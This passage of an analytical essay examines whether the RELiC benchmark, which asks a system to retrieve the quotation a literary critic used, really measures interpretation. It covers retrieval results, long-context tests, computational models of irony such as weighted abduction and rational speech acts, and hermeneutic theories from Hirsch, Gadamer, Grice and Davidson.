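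### The fantasy of possession

One test item comes from Bernard Paris's 1978 book on Austen's characters. Elizabeth has refused to marry Darcy and is touring Pemberley, his country house, with her aunt and uncle, the Gardiners. Paris writes that she is "caught up for a moment or two in a fantasy of possession" and quotes the novel. After the quotation, he says Elizabeth remembers that she could never have had the Gardiners to stay. He calls this "a lucky recollection" because it keeps her from feeling something like regret.

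BM25 selected the lines Paris paraphrases there, "I should not have been allowed to invite them" and the narrator's comment that this was a lucky recollection. Those lines share fifteen different words with his two sentences, including "allowed", "invite", "lucky", "recollection" and "regret". In the passage he quoted, which begins "And of this place", Elizabeth thinks that she might have been mistress of Pemberley. That passage shares only "of", "thought", "she", "have" and "been" with his sentences.

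A human reader would hardly consider the passage BM25 chose. It expresses the end of the fantasy, and a critic has little reason to quote a line and then paraphrase it. Here the shared words are evidence that the passage is wrong, but BM25 cannot count them against it.

Dense-RELiC found the right passage, but a single right answer cannot show how it did so. It may have picked up the connection between a fantasy and "might have been", or it may have relied on the simpler association between being "mistress" of a house and possessing it. A program could learn that association without grasping that Elizabeth is imagining a life she has turned down.

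### Learned similarity

The second step of the argument, that a program that matches texts by surface similarity will fail, is nearly true of BM25. But dense-RELiC also matches texts by a similarity score, and it found the right passage seven times as often, in books that were not in its training data: *Pride and Prejudice*, *Persuasion*, *Heart of Darkness*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Tender Is the Night*. So it had learned something about how criticism relates to quotations that carries over from one book to another.

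How far the result generalizes is less clear. The training books included two other Austen novels, *Sense and Sensibility* and *Mansfield Park*, and *This Side of Paradise* by F. Scott Fitzgerald, who wrote two of the test novels. Joseph Conrad is the only test author with no book in the training set. A separate score for his *Heart of Darkness* would help show how much of the success came from familiarity with Austen, Fitzgerald and their critics.

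BM25 scores surface similarity by the words two texts share, while Dense-RELiC scores a learned similarity, based on which kinds of passage went with which kinds of criticism in about 63,000 training examples. The second step is roughly right if it covers only surface similarity, but then learned similarity remains another way to succeed. The results don't support extending the step to every kind of similarity score. Dense-RELiC got nine questions out of ten wrong, but it was a small system that took about four hours to train on one graphics card, so its score is a poor guide to the limits of the method.

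One could argue that learning which passages support which claims is learning to interpret. Thai and colleagues ran a test that helps to judge this, giving their retriever short descriptions they had written themselves, including "Elizabeth displays frustration towards her mother". The top two results were a wish that "my dear mother had more command over herself" and a complaint that begins "My mother means well". Neither contains Elizabeth's name or the word "frustration". Thai and colleagues count both as relevant, although in the novel Elizabeth's sister Jane says them.

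Dense-RELiC had matched frustration with suffering, which BM25 could not have done because it only counts words. But dense-RELiC had no way to identify the speaker, because it was given each passage without the surrounding scene. It also sometimes returned passages that were on the right topic but were not what was requested. When Thai and colleagues searched for examples of the slogans that children in *Brave New World* are taught in their sleep, the top result was a sentence about the discovery of sleep-teaching.

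### Other ways to find the passage

Even when no kind of similarity helps locate the passage, a program may find it without interpreting it. Modern language models have more ways to do this than a 2022 retriever did.

One explanation is the continuity of the critic's prose. Language models are trained to predict what comes next, and a critic's sentence often narrows down what can follow it. In one item, the critic writes just before the gap that Marlow, the narrator of *Heart of Darkness*, "informs us, approvingly", so the missing passage should be in the first person and admiring. In 19 of the 151 examples that Thai and colleagues classed as evidence for a claim, the critic refers explicitly to a particular "sentence", "passage", "scene" or the like. Dense-RELiC achieved most of its score when given only the sentences next to the gap, which fits this explanation, although those sentences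 also tend to contain the claim. To separate the effect of continuity from that of the claim, a researcher could restate each claim as a freestanding sentence, with no gap to fill, and see whether the program still finds the passage.

A program could also work out which part of the plot the critic is discussing. BM25's wrong answer in the Pemberley example comes only a few lines after the right one, so a program that searched the sentences around it would have had very few to choose from. Dense-RELiC could not do this, because it has no information about a passage's position, but a model that reads the whole novel can. Drawing all the wrong answers from the same scene as the right one would control for this. In the Pemberley example, the program would then have to distinguish Elizabeth's fantasy from her second thoughts.

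Critics quote some lines more often than others. RELiC has an average of 995 items per book. If 20 of a book's items had the same missing line, a program that always gave that line would score 2 percent on the book without reading any criticism, which is more than BM25 scored overall. A researcher could measure how much a program gains this way by testing it with the criticism hidden. To remove the advantage, the researcher could find two critics who quote different lines from the same scene and ask the program to match each critic's claim to the right line. Each line is the correct answer for one of the claims, so favoring the more famous line would not help.

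Finally, a model may have memorised the book or what people have written about it. One critic writes that *Pride and Prejudice* is "delicious from the opening sentence" and then quotes that sentence. Human readers recognised the answer at once. Dense-RELiC instead chose the line in which Mrs. Bennet announces that Netherfield Park has been let, presumably because the critic goes on to mention Netherfield. A model that had memorised the novel would get this right without interpreting anything, and so would a much simpler program that could identify the first sentence. The cleanest control is to use novels and criticism that appeared after the model's training. Another is to alter the text so that the memorised answer is wrong.

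The 2022 experiments didn't include these controls. A test that excluded everything except interpretation would also be less like ordinary reading. People looking for a quotation usually start by remembering roughly where it comes in the story, and nobody thinks this disqualifies what they do next.

### Tests without shared words

Researchers who study long documents have tried to remove surface similarity directly. They usually use the needle-in-a-haystack test, introduced in 2023, which hides one sentence in a long text and asks a question about it. In early versions, the question repeated words from the hidden sentence, so a model could find that sentence by matching them. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the hidden sentence is also easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it. RELiC doesn't have this problem, because all its candidates come from the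 same story.

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, wrote questions that share almost no words with the needle, the sentence hidden in the text. The needle might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. A model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. They tested 13 models, and nearly all did well on short texts. At 32,000 tokens (the word fragments into which models divide text), 11 models scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3 to 69.7 percent. When the questions used the needle's own words, the task was easy even in long texts. Adding an irrelevant sentence that shared words with the question made the task harder.

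The strongest models have since largely overcome this. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to a million characters, longer than *Pride and Prejudice*. In one needle, a character called Stuart has been vegan for years. A "one-hop" question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals. A "two-hop" question asks who cannot eat brandade, so the model also has to know that brandade is made with salt cod.

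At full length, GPT-5 correctly answered all 16 one-hop questions and 15 of the 16 two-hop questions. Gemini 3 Flash got 16 and 13 right, and GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, got 8 and 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not process a million characters, and its two-hop score fell from 14 at 10,000 characters to 8 at 700,000. With so few questions, small differences mean little. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, got only 11 two-hop questions right in the shortest text, fewer than in the longest.

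Small models still do badly. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's score on the original test falls from 30.6 percent at about 4,000 tokens to 4.0 percent at 32,000. The larger Qwen2.5-7B falls from 36.7 to 17.2 percent. The paper's method, which adjusts how a model encodes the positions of words to suit the question, raised the larger model's score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5 percent. So part of the apparent inability to make the connection was difficulty using the text.

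In *UNREAL* (2026), wrong passages that a retriever had picked as likely answers lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages did. Each RELiC question has thousands of candidate passages about the same people and places, so low RELiC scores may partly reflect this kind of interference.

Banerjee and colleagues also used the hidden sentences to compare how BM25, an embedding retriever, and a reranker rank passages. A reranker is a trained model that takes the question and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. This comparison directly tests whether learned similarity differs from surface similarity. For each method, they found how many top-ranked passages they would have to keep to include the evidence for every question. At a million characters, the text had 5,671 passages.

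| Method | Passages needed, one-hop | Passages needed, two-hop |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 307 | 1,061 |
| Embeddings | 104 | 920 |
| Reranker | 1 | 149 |

For one-hop questions, the reranker always put the right sentence first, even though "fish" and "vegan" share no letters. Embeddings did better than BM25, but their advantage almost disappeared on two-hop questions. Irrelevant details also affected their similarity scores. Changing only the character's name changed the score, and rewording the needle to remove "he" raised it for most names. An embedding score thus reflects incidental wording as well as meaning, and a model that reads both texts together can do much better. Dense-RELiC uses separate networks, so its performance is a poor guide to what trained matching can achieve.

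NoLiMa also provides a counterexample to the reasoning behind RELiC. Its questions, like RELiC's, can't be answered by matching words, but they require factual knowledge rather than literary interpretation. One requires knowing that vegans don't eat fish and that brandade contains it. BM25's failure on RELiC therefore cannot by itself show that RELiC requires interpretation. The evidence for that has to come from the items themselves, such as the Pemberley item, which requires seeing that imagining oneself as mistress of a house is a fantasy of possessing it.

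The same experiments suggest ways to test whether a model uses the text and reasons about it. To see whether models relied on memory, Banerjee and colleagues planted false statements, such as the claim that black coffee is made with steamed milk, and asked questions whose answers depended on them. Average accuracy was 69 percent on these questions and 76 percent on questions based on true statements, so the models usually followed the text even when it contradicted what they had learned.

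In another comparison, they asked models to write up to three sentences of reasoning before answering and citing their evidence. This raised accuracy on two-hop questions for every model, by an average of 12 points, but accuracy on one-hop questions rose by only 2 points. The extra sentences helped most when an answer depended on an unstated step, such as the one from brandade to fish. Monaghan's claim about Elizabeth depends on several such steps.

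## How a reader gets from a passage to a claim about it

A reader can look up whether brandade contains fish, but a critic who thinks Elizabeth is mocking her hosts has to infer it from her words, her situation and some assumptions about how people talk. Psychologists who study reading have tried to separate this kind of inference from the other things readers do.

### Inferences inside the story and beyond it

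In Alice Walker's short story *The Flowers*, a girl called Myop is gathering flowers near her family's sharecropper cabin when she steps on a dead man's face. She picks a wild rose growing nearby and finds the rotted remains of a noose around its root. Another piece of the rope hangs from an oak. She lays down her flowers, and the story ends with the line "And the summer was over."

In *Constructing Mental Models in Literary Reading*, McCarthy, Magliano and colleagues use this story to show how much a reader adds to the words. A reader who remembers that Myop was picking a rose when she saw the noose is only recalling the text. To make sense of rope in two places, the reader must infer that the noose broke and part of it fell. Psychologists call this a bridging inference because it connects one sentence with another. The conclusion that someone lynched the man is an elaborative inference.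 It draws on knowledge of American history but is still about what happened in the story. An interpretive inference goes beyond the story, for example to the idea that Myop's flowers stand for the innocence she loses when she finds the noose.

McCarthy and Susan Goldman used a similar division to score essays about Kurt Vonnegut's *Harrison Bergeron*, in which two rebels are killed. They counted restatements of events as paraphrase and the explanation that the two were shot "because they broke the law" as a text-based inference. The comment that society often stifles people who dare to be different counted as interpretive because it is about the world at large. Readers whose instructions encouraged a literary approach wrote less than the others but made more interpretive inferences.

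By that standard, Monaghan's claim is a borderline case, because he is describing what one character does to another, and a strict scorer might count that as a text-based inference. For literary criticism, it is better to define an interpretive inference more broadly, as the reasoning that links a passage to a claim about what it means or does. This definition covers both Elizabeth's irony and Myop's flowers. But it also means that some of the interpretation in RELiC is what a psychologist might call skillfully following the story.

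Interpretive inference also differs from logical entailment. If Darcy is walking with Miss Bingley and Mrs. Hurst, then he is walking with Miss Bingley, and nothing else in the novel could change that. The inference that Elizabeth is mocking them is less secure. If an earlier chapter had shown the four as old friends who teased each other about landscape painting, the same words would be an affectionate joke.

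### Claim, evidence and warrant

In a critic's argument, the claim is what the critic wants readers to accept, the evidence is the passage, and the warrant is the reason the passage supports the claim. If someone doubts that Elizabeth's reply groups Darcy with the sisters, Monaghan would need a more general statement, such as that people who have just been snubbed seldom sincerely compliment those who snubbed them. Quoting more of the novel won't settle the doubt, because the doubter can ask how the new quotation supports the claim.

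Critics rarely spell out their warrants. In one RELiC item, the critic Hartstein writes that the whale in *Moby-Dick* raises the question of "the knowability of space". He then quotes the narrator saying that someone could almost stand in the whale's spout and still be "undecided as to what it is precisely". The unstated warrant is that if a man can stand inside something without knowing what it is, closeness doesn't guarantee knowledge. RELiC removes the quotation, and to identify it by interpretation, a solver has to look for a passage that a warrant like this would connect to the claim.

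Other items have no warrant of this kind. In one, the critic Blackstone retells a chapel service from Virginia Woolf's *Jacob's Room*, during which Jacob's mind wanders to a lantern, a toad and some moths. In the missing quotation, Jacob catches a friend's eye, looks at him sternly and winks. Blackstone makes no argument about the wink, and the quotation belongs there because it comes next in the story.

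The sentence from *O Pioneers!* about a human face set toward the land "with love and yearning" appears in both kinds of item. Helmick quotes it to support the claim that the heroine, Alexandra, has "an intensely personal" relationship with the earth. The warrant is that people usually feel love and yearning for other people, so someone who looks at land that way is treating it as a person. Woodress quotes the same sentence in a plot summary, saying beforehand only that Alexandra is facing the future after her father's death. He follows it with the sentence that ends the same paragraph of the novel, which says that a country's history begins "in the heart of a man or a woman". A program that had the whole book could find that closing sentence, then find the earlier one a few lines above it.

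Of the 200 items that Thai and colleagues examined by hand, 49 either used the quotation in a plot summary, as Woodress does, or were not literary analysis. Those that were not literary analysis included badly scanned pages from the novels and a discussion of the film of *The Age of Innocence*. A table in the same paper gives slightly different counts, with two more quotations supporting claims and six fewer supporting summaries. By either count, about a quarter of the items may need no literary interpretation. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 18 and 31 percent.

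A program that solved only those items would score about 24 percent, more than twice dense-RELiC's 9.4. So a program could score well above the 2022 results without interpreting anything, though dense-RELiC didn't necessarily get its points that way. Items like the one from *Jacob's Room* are probably very hard for a retriever that sees each passage in isolation, because the critic's text doesn't refer to the quotation. They should be much easier for a model that can read the whole novel in order, and its score could rise for that reason alone.

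### What Mrs. Bennet means by "got"

Another critic, McEwan, writes that a single word can be enough to reveal "Mrs Bennet's idea of marriage as a market", and then quotes her. Mrs. Bennet is Elizabeth's mother. In the missing passage, the speaker says that she doesn't blame Jane, "for Jane would have got Mr. Bingley if she could." A reader needs several premises to connect the two:

1. The speaker is Mrs. Bennet. The passage has only "she", so this has to come from the scene, in which she is complaining to her sister-in-law about her daughters' failure to marry.
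2. The word McEwan has in mind is "got". He doesn't name it, so the reader has to try out the candidates.
3. People usually get goods, by buying or winning them. "Accepted" or "married" would have fitted the sentence too, and would have made Bingley sound less like a purchase.
4. When characters speak without thinking, their choice of words shows what they take for granted.

Someone could object to the third premise because "to get a husband" was an ordinary phrase, which makes "got" weak evidence by itself. Elizabeth also talks about what she would do if she were "determined to get a rich husband". But she is describing a calculating approach to marriage that she doesn't share, so her use of the phrase fits McEwan's reading. Mrs. Bennet says much the same thing in earnest, and "got" is persuasive because it fits everything else she says about marriage.

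Dense-RELiC ranked this passage below a thousand others. It ranked another of Mrs. Bennet's lines higher, "You must and shall be married by a special licence". That line has the right speaker, the right topic and the word "married", but nothing in it describes a husband as something to acquire. Three human readers each picked the right passage from three options.

### The premises behind "charmingly grouped"

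The reader has to supply even more to interpret Elizabeth's reply in the shrubbery. They have to take "you" to mean Darcy, Miss Bingley and Mrs. Hurst together, know that the three have left her no room on the path, and assume that someone in her position is unlikely to be sincerely admiring the view. The reader can then conclude that the compliment is ironic, but Monaghan's claim also requires that mockery aimed at a group falls on every member, and that Elizabeth already thinks the sisters snobbish, so that putting Darcy with them is an insult.

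Monaghan's claim is about what Elizabeth does with her words, and she can group Darcy with the sisters unfairly. Darcy behaved better than his companions, since he noticed the rudeness and proposed a wider path. A solver who confused what is true of Darcy with what Elizabeth implies about him might therefore reject the right passage.

Monaghan had to think of this claim himself, whereas anyone who attempts the RELiC item is given it. The difference matters for human readers. According to McCarthy and colleagues, literary experts readily make interpretive inferences as they read, while students mostly paraphrase. But students can often make such inferences afterwards if prompted, for instance by being asked to identify a symbol. A critic's claim is an even stronger prompt, because it contains the interpretation. RELiC therefore tests whether a program can recognise the evidence for a reading,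 and a program could do that well without producing a reading of its own.

### Looking for the cheapest explanation

Two formal models describe how a reader might choose among interpretations. One treats interpretation as abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to its best explanation, as when a doctor infers pneumonia from chest pains. Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues applied this idea to language in the 1980s in *Interpretation as Abduction*, using a program called TACITUS that processed reports of machinery breakdowns. In their view, interpreting a sentence means finding the best explanation of why it would be true.

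TACITUS translated each sentence into a logical formula and tried to prove the formula from its knowledge base. It could assume whatever it couldn't prove, but each assumption had a cost, which Hobbs and colleagues express in dollars. Assuming a new object exists costs $1 if the writer introduces it with "a" and $10 if the writer uses "the", because "the" suggests that the reader should already know which object is meant. The best interpretation is the one with the lowest total cost.

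One of their examples is "Inspection of oil filter revealed metal particles." The sentence doesn't state where the particles were. But an inspection is a way of learning something about an object's function, a filter's function is to capture particles, and to reveal something is to cause someone to learn it. If the two cases of learning are the same event, and the particles are the ones the filter captured, then a few assumptions explain the whole sentence, and it follows that the particles were in the filter.

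To find deeper explanations, the program uses weighted rules of the form

*P*<sub>1</sub><sup>0.6</sup> ∧ *P*<sub>2</sub><sup>0.6</sup> → *Q*

This means that *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> together would explain *Q*, and that assuming either of them costs 0.6 times as much as assuming *Q*. If assuming *Q* costs $10, explaining it by assuming *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> costs $6 + $6 = $12, so the program assumes *Q* without explaining it. But suppose a second fact, which also costs $10 to assume, follows from *P*<sub>2</sub> and *P*<sub>3</sub> with the same weights. Assuming both facts costs $20, while explaining both costs $18, because the program counts the cost of *P*<sub>2</sub> only once.

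The same arithmetic works for Elizabeth's reply, using assumptions chosen only for illustration. She compliments three people who have just left her out, and she walks away although Darcy has offered to make room. Each of these odd facts costs $10 to accept without explanation. An ironic reading assumes that she dislikes their company, that she is mocking them, and that she would rather walk alone. A sincere reading assumes that she finds the group pretty, that she means what she says, and that she would give up a walk to preserve the view. In each reading, the first assumption helps to explain both facts.

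| Reading | Cost from this scene alone | Cost if the reader already knows she dislikes their company |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | $20 | $20 |
| Ironic | $18 | $12 |
| Sincere | $18 | $18 |

The scene alone supports both readings equally, because Elizabeth's pretended reason for leaving would explain her behaviour if she meant it. A reader who has already seen in the earlier chapters that she dislikes the company doesn't have to assume it, so the ironic reading costs $6 less and is preferred.

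The model also partly explains how careful critics work. One odd word may be an accident, and under these weights accepting it scores better than explaining it. A deeper reading becomes worthwhile only when one assumption accounts for several details. Hobbs and colleagues describe a trade-off in which specific assumptions are more informative but vague ones are more likely to be correct. They add in a footnote that sometimes a detail has no deeper meaning.

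The weakness is in the costs. If the weights in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.6, explaining a single fact would cost $8, and the program would look for hidden meanings in every oddity. Hobbs and colleagues wanted the weights to depend on probabilities, but in practice they set them by "a rough, intuitive sense" of how much each part contributes and then adjusted them on sample texts. For example, being a car counts for more than having no top when the program decides whether something is a convertible. *Implementing Weighted Abduction in Markov Logic*, a later paper by Blythe, Hobbs and colleagues, acknowledges that the method "has no clear probabilistic semantics", so the costs don't correspond to probabilities in any definite way, and proposes rebuilding it on a system that does use probabilities.

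Some of the costs also reflect both how doubtful an assumption is and how much the reader needs to work out its details. In the phrase "lube-oil alarm", assuming that there is some relation between the oil and the alarm costs $20, because a reader who can't identify the relation hasn't understood the phrase. If the cost measured only doubt, it should be close to zero, since nobody doubts that there is a relation. A critic faces the same problem with a passage that obviously matters but whose point is obscure.

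### Asking why the speaker chose those words

The rational speech act model starts from probabilities. It treats the listener as reasoning about a speaker, who in turn is reasoning about a simpler listener. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)2*, set out the basic version in three steps, for an utterance *u* and a possible meaning *m*:

*L*<sub>0</sub>(*m* | *u*) ∝ [1 if *u* is literally true of *m*, otherwise 0] × *P*(*m*)

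*S*<sub>1</sub>(*u* | *m*) ∝ *L*<sub>0</sub>(*m* | *u*)<sup>α</sup> × *P*(*u*)

*L*<sub>1</sub>(*m* | *u*) ∝ *S*<sub>1</sub>(*u* | *m*) × *P*(*m*)

The sign ∝ means that the values are scaled to add up to 1. *L*<sub>0</sub> is a literal listener, who rules out every meaning that would make the utterance false. *S*<sub>1</sub> is a speaker who prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning, and α controls how strong that preference is. *L*<sub>1</sub> is the listener the model is meant to describe, who works out which meaning would have made a speaker choose these words. *P*(*m*) is the prior probability of each meaning in that situation, before anyone speaks.

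Suppose someone says that some of the guests were rude. This is literally true whether all of them were rude or only some. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the literal listener gives each a probability of 0.5. But a speaker who meant "all" could have been clearer by saying "all". If α is 1 and the speaker has no other reason to prefer either word, a speaker who meant "all" says "some" only a third of the time. A speaker who meant "not all" has to say "some". A listener who takes this into account therefore gives "not all" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

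This version can't handle irony. If someone looks out at a blizzard and says "The weather is amazing", the literal listener assigns a probability of zero to every other kind of weather. The later steps can't raise a probability of zero, so the model's output is that the weather is amazing.

Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, get around this by making the listener unsure what the speaker is talking about. The speaker may want to convey the state of the weather, *s*, or some aspect of a feeling about it, *A*. The topic, *q*, decides which parts of the message have to be accurate:

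*S*(*u* | *s*, *A*, *q*) ∝ [Σ *L*<sub>0</sub>(*s*′, *A*′ | *u*)]<sup>λ</sup>

*L*(*s*, *A* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) *P*(*A* | *s*) Σ<sub>*q*</sub> *P*(*q*) *S*(*u* | *s*, *A*, *q*)

The first sum covers every combination of weather and feeling that matches the speaker's on the topic *q*, and λ plays the same role as α. If the topic is only how strongly the speaker feels, "terrible" is a good word for glorious sunshine, because a literal listener would get the weather wrong but the strength of feeling right. When Kao and Goodman removed strength of feeling from their model and kept only whether the feeling was good or bad, the model interpreted "terrible" literally on a fine day.

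The last step is easy to work by hand for Elizabeth's remark. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before she speaks, a reader thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she feels disdain for the group and a 0.2 chance that she admires it. Suppose also that someone who felt disdain would say something like "charmingly grouped" with probability 0.15, and an admirer with probability 0.3. Then

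*P*(disdain | words) = (0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.12/0.18 ≈ 0.67

A reader who started by giving each feeling a probability of 0.5 would now give disdain 0.075/0.225, or about 0.33, and would take the remark as sincere. With these likelihoods, the ironic reading is more probable only if the reader already gave disdain a probability above two thirds before the remark.

The wording can also matter. A careful reader might think that even an admirer would be unlikely to tell her hosts that they make a good picture, and so lower the probability of an admirer saying it from 0.3 to 0.1. The ironic reading would then have a probability of 0.6 even with equal priors. In this model, knowledge of the earlier plot mostly affects the prior, and close reading mostly affects the likelihoods.

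### Where the numbers come from

Kao and Goodman measured their priors by showing 49 people nine photographs of sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and asking how someone looking at each scene would rate the weather and feel about it. A second group of 59 people saw the same photographs with a remark such as "The weather is terrible" and interpreted the remark. The table shows how closely several models matched the second group's interpretations, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

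| Model | State of the weather | Good or bad feeling | Strength of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal meaning of the words | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Photograph only, ignoring the words | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Speech act model without strength of feeling | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Full speech act model | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The full model fits best, though Kao and Goodman chose λ and the probabilities of the three topics to fit these same interpretations. Predictions from the photograph alone also fit surprisingly well. For the state of the weather, most of the model's success comes from what people expected before anyone spoke.

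Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found a similar result with Mistral-7B, a small language model. They added a hidden variable for the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as literal speech or irony. Their simulated listener interprets a remark under each strategy, then averages the interpretations according to how likely each strategy is. They tested this on 25 short scenes with an ironic remark, such as a teacher calling a weak student "really sharp", and 25 with a sincere one. Adding the variable raised the average probability the model gave to the correct meaning of the ironic remarks from 0.48 to above 0.8. But on the sincere remarks, even the best version lowered that probability from 0.95 to 0.77, because it assigned too much probability to irony.

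They then gave all the meanings the same prior probability to see how much the prior contributed. In the best version of the full listener, the probability of the correct meaning fell from 0.84 to 0.51. They concluded that most of the improvement from this last step came from the prior rather than from reasoning about the speaker.

A reader of literature has to form a prior by interpreting the text. Nothing outside the novel records Elizabeth's opinion of Darcy, so a reader's estimate that she feels disdain comes from interpreting nine chapters. Most of the interpretation that a comprehension test should measure goes into reaching that estimate, which the example replaces with an invented 0.8. The abduction example leaves out the same step by making its assumption free. Both models explain how readers combine existing expectations with a passage, and why sensible readers with different expectations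 can disagree about it, but not how readers form those expectations.

The modeller also has to decide which meanings are possible. In the weather studies there are five, from terrible to amazing, and irony roughly reverses them. "Charmingly grouped" has no such opposite. Monaghan doesn't think Elizabeth means that the three are badly arranged, and a model that considered only "well grouped" and "badly grouped" couldn't reach his reading. Kao and Goodman acknowledge that their model leaves out two well-known theories of irony. One is that ironic speakers echo an earlier remark or a shared standard, and the other is that they pretend to be someone who would mean the words. Elizabeth seems to do both, since she borrows the language of Gilpin's guidebooks and plays a tourist admiring a view.

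Psychologists can't yet fill these gaps. McCarthy notes in *A critical review of cognitive approaches to literary interpretation and comprehension* that they know little about the mental processes involved in constructing an interpretation. Comparisons of experts and students suggest where some of the premises come from. Students often notice that a passage is strange but tend to put this down to their own confusion, whereas an expert would infer that the author made it strange for a reason. When students offer an interpretation, it is often a cheerful moral such as "never give up", even if the story ends badly.

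To interpret a text, readers seem to need more than instruction in how to read. In one study that McCarthy and colleagues describe, beginners who were told to interpret a story did so only if they knew both the conventions of literary style and some common literary themes. In another, poetry experts read poems outside their specialism. They could still pick out the lines that mattered, but said they would need to know more about the genre and the period's other poets to say what those lines meant.

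## General theories of interpretation, and whether readers need them

Knowing a period's poets helps a reader with that period's poems, and knowing how Elizabeth treats rude people helps with the scene in the shrubbery. Both are local knowledge. Thai and colleagues want something broader when they write that RELiC requires models to "apply general theories of interpretation". A general theory of interpretation is a set of principles meant to explain, for any text, what makes a reading correct or well supported. "Austen's heroines are seldom sincere when they are extravagantly polite" is not general, because it doesn't help a reader interpret *Moby-Dick*. A survey of what readers do with every kind of text would be general, but it would not be a theory of interpretation unless it also explained when their readings are right.

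Several writers have offered theories of this kind, or something close to one. They disagree about what a correct reading is correct about.

### The author's will

The American critic E. D. Hirsch gave the strictest version in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). For him, a text means what its author willed to convey by its words, as long as those words can convey it, so an author can't mean just anything by a sentence. He holds that this meaning stays fixed while what he calls its significance, or how it relates to something else, such as a later reader's life or politics, changes all the time. He thinks that without a fixed meaning, two critics who seem to disagree about a poem would merely be talking about different things.

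Since nobody can observe what an author intended, Hirsch treats a reading as a hypothesis. The critic weighs it against the language of the period, the genre and the author's other work, and can show only that it is probable. Biography can therefore be evidence of meaning. Austen's brother Henry wrote that she had loved Gilpin's books on the picturesque from an early age, which makes it likely that she intended Elizabeth's joke about cattle. If she had never heard of Gilpin, Hirsch would have to call the joke a coincidence that later readers noticed.

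### The circle, and the reader's own standpoint

Friedrich Schleiermacher, a German theologian, lectured on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, in the early nineteenth century. Scholars already had rules for reading scripture, law and the Greek and Latin classics, but he wanted a single discipline for all of these and for ordinary conversation. He assumed that misunderstanding happens by default, so a reader has to work against it at every point. This work is partly grammatical, finding out what the words could mean in the language the author shared with the first readers, and partly psychological, finding out how the words express that particular author's thinking.

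Both kinds of work face the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader needs the whole to understand the parts and the parts to understand the whole. Schleiermacher suggests reading quickly for a rough idea of the whole and then repeatedly correcting it. In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) describe a reader who studies the imagery of one line, revises her idea of the poem, and then rereads the line with that idea in mind.

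Hans-Georg Gadamer, in *Truth and Method* (1960), denied that readers can leave their own standpoint behind when they interpret a text. They need expectations to begin reading at all, and he calls these prejudices, in the old sense of judgements made in advance. When understanding succeeds, the reader's outlook and the text's combine in what he calls a fusion of horizons. The nearest thing to a rule in his book is that readers should presume a text is coherent and contains something true about its subject until that presumption breaks down. But Gadamer insisted that he was describing what happens whenever people understand something, not offering a method. His account is as general as Hirsch's but gives much less help in telling good readings from bad ones.

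### What a speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice started from conversation. In his 1957 paper *Meaning*, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends:

1. that an audience respond in a certain way, for example by believing something;
2. that the audience recognise this intention;
3. that the audience respond in that way partly because they recognise it.

The third condition excludes cases like Herod showing Salome the head of John the Baptist. Herod wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but the head would convince her anyway.

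Grice later explained how people convey more than they literally say. Hearers presume that a speaker is cooperating, which involves giving the right amount of information, being truthful, keeping to the point and being clear. When a speaker openly breaks one of these maxims, hearers look for another message the speaker could be trying to convey. Elizabeth's compliment openly breaks the maxim of truthfulness, so hearers who presume that she is still cooperating will look for another message, most likely mockery. The rational speech act model is a quantitative version of Grice's idea.

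Elizabeth runs off cheerfully as soon as she has spoken, and nobody in the group shows any sign of having caught the joke. If she was amusing only herself, she didn't intend Darcy to recognise the mockery, so by Grice's definition she didn't *mean* it as a message to him. Austen, however, clearly intends her readers to recognise it. Anyone applying Grice's definition to a novel has to apply it twice, to the character addressing other characters and to the author addressing the reader, and the two results can differ.

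### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson made the problem harder in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) by removing the shared language. He asked what a person could know that would let them understand a complete stranger, and how they could come to know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that he wanted a theory that would give the conditions under which each sentence of the speaker's language is true, rather than a definition of meaning or a list of the things that words mean. In his example, Kurt, a German speaker, accepts "Es regnet" at noon on a Saturday, when it is raining near him. After many such observations, the interpreter hypothesizes that "Es regnet" is true when someone says it if and only if it is raining near that person at that time.

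But whether Kurt accepts a sentence depends both on what he takes it to mean and on what he believes. If he says "Es regnet" under a clear sky, he may mean something other than rain, or he may be wrong about the weather, and the interpreter can't tell which from the utterance alone. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to choose the interpretation that makes the speaker consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. He thought this was necessary rather than generous, because an interpreter who took most of Kurt's beliefs to be false would have no reason to think Kurt was talking about the weather at all.

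### One poem, two verdicts

William Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" has eight lines. In the first four, the speaker remembers a woman who seemed beyond the reach of time. In the last four, she is dead, without motion or force:

> Rolled round in earth's diurnal course,
> With rocks, and stones, and trees.

The critic Cleanth Brooks hears horror in this, because the speaker sees someone he loved whirled about among lifeless things. F. W. Bateson hears consolation, because the dead woman has joined the life of nature and become grander than she was. Hirsch used these two readings as a test case. He thought both were coherent and permitted by the words. He preferred Bateson's because Wordsworth tended to think of rocks and trees as alive when he wrote the poem, and so was unlikely to use them as images of deadness.

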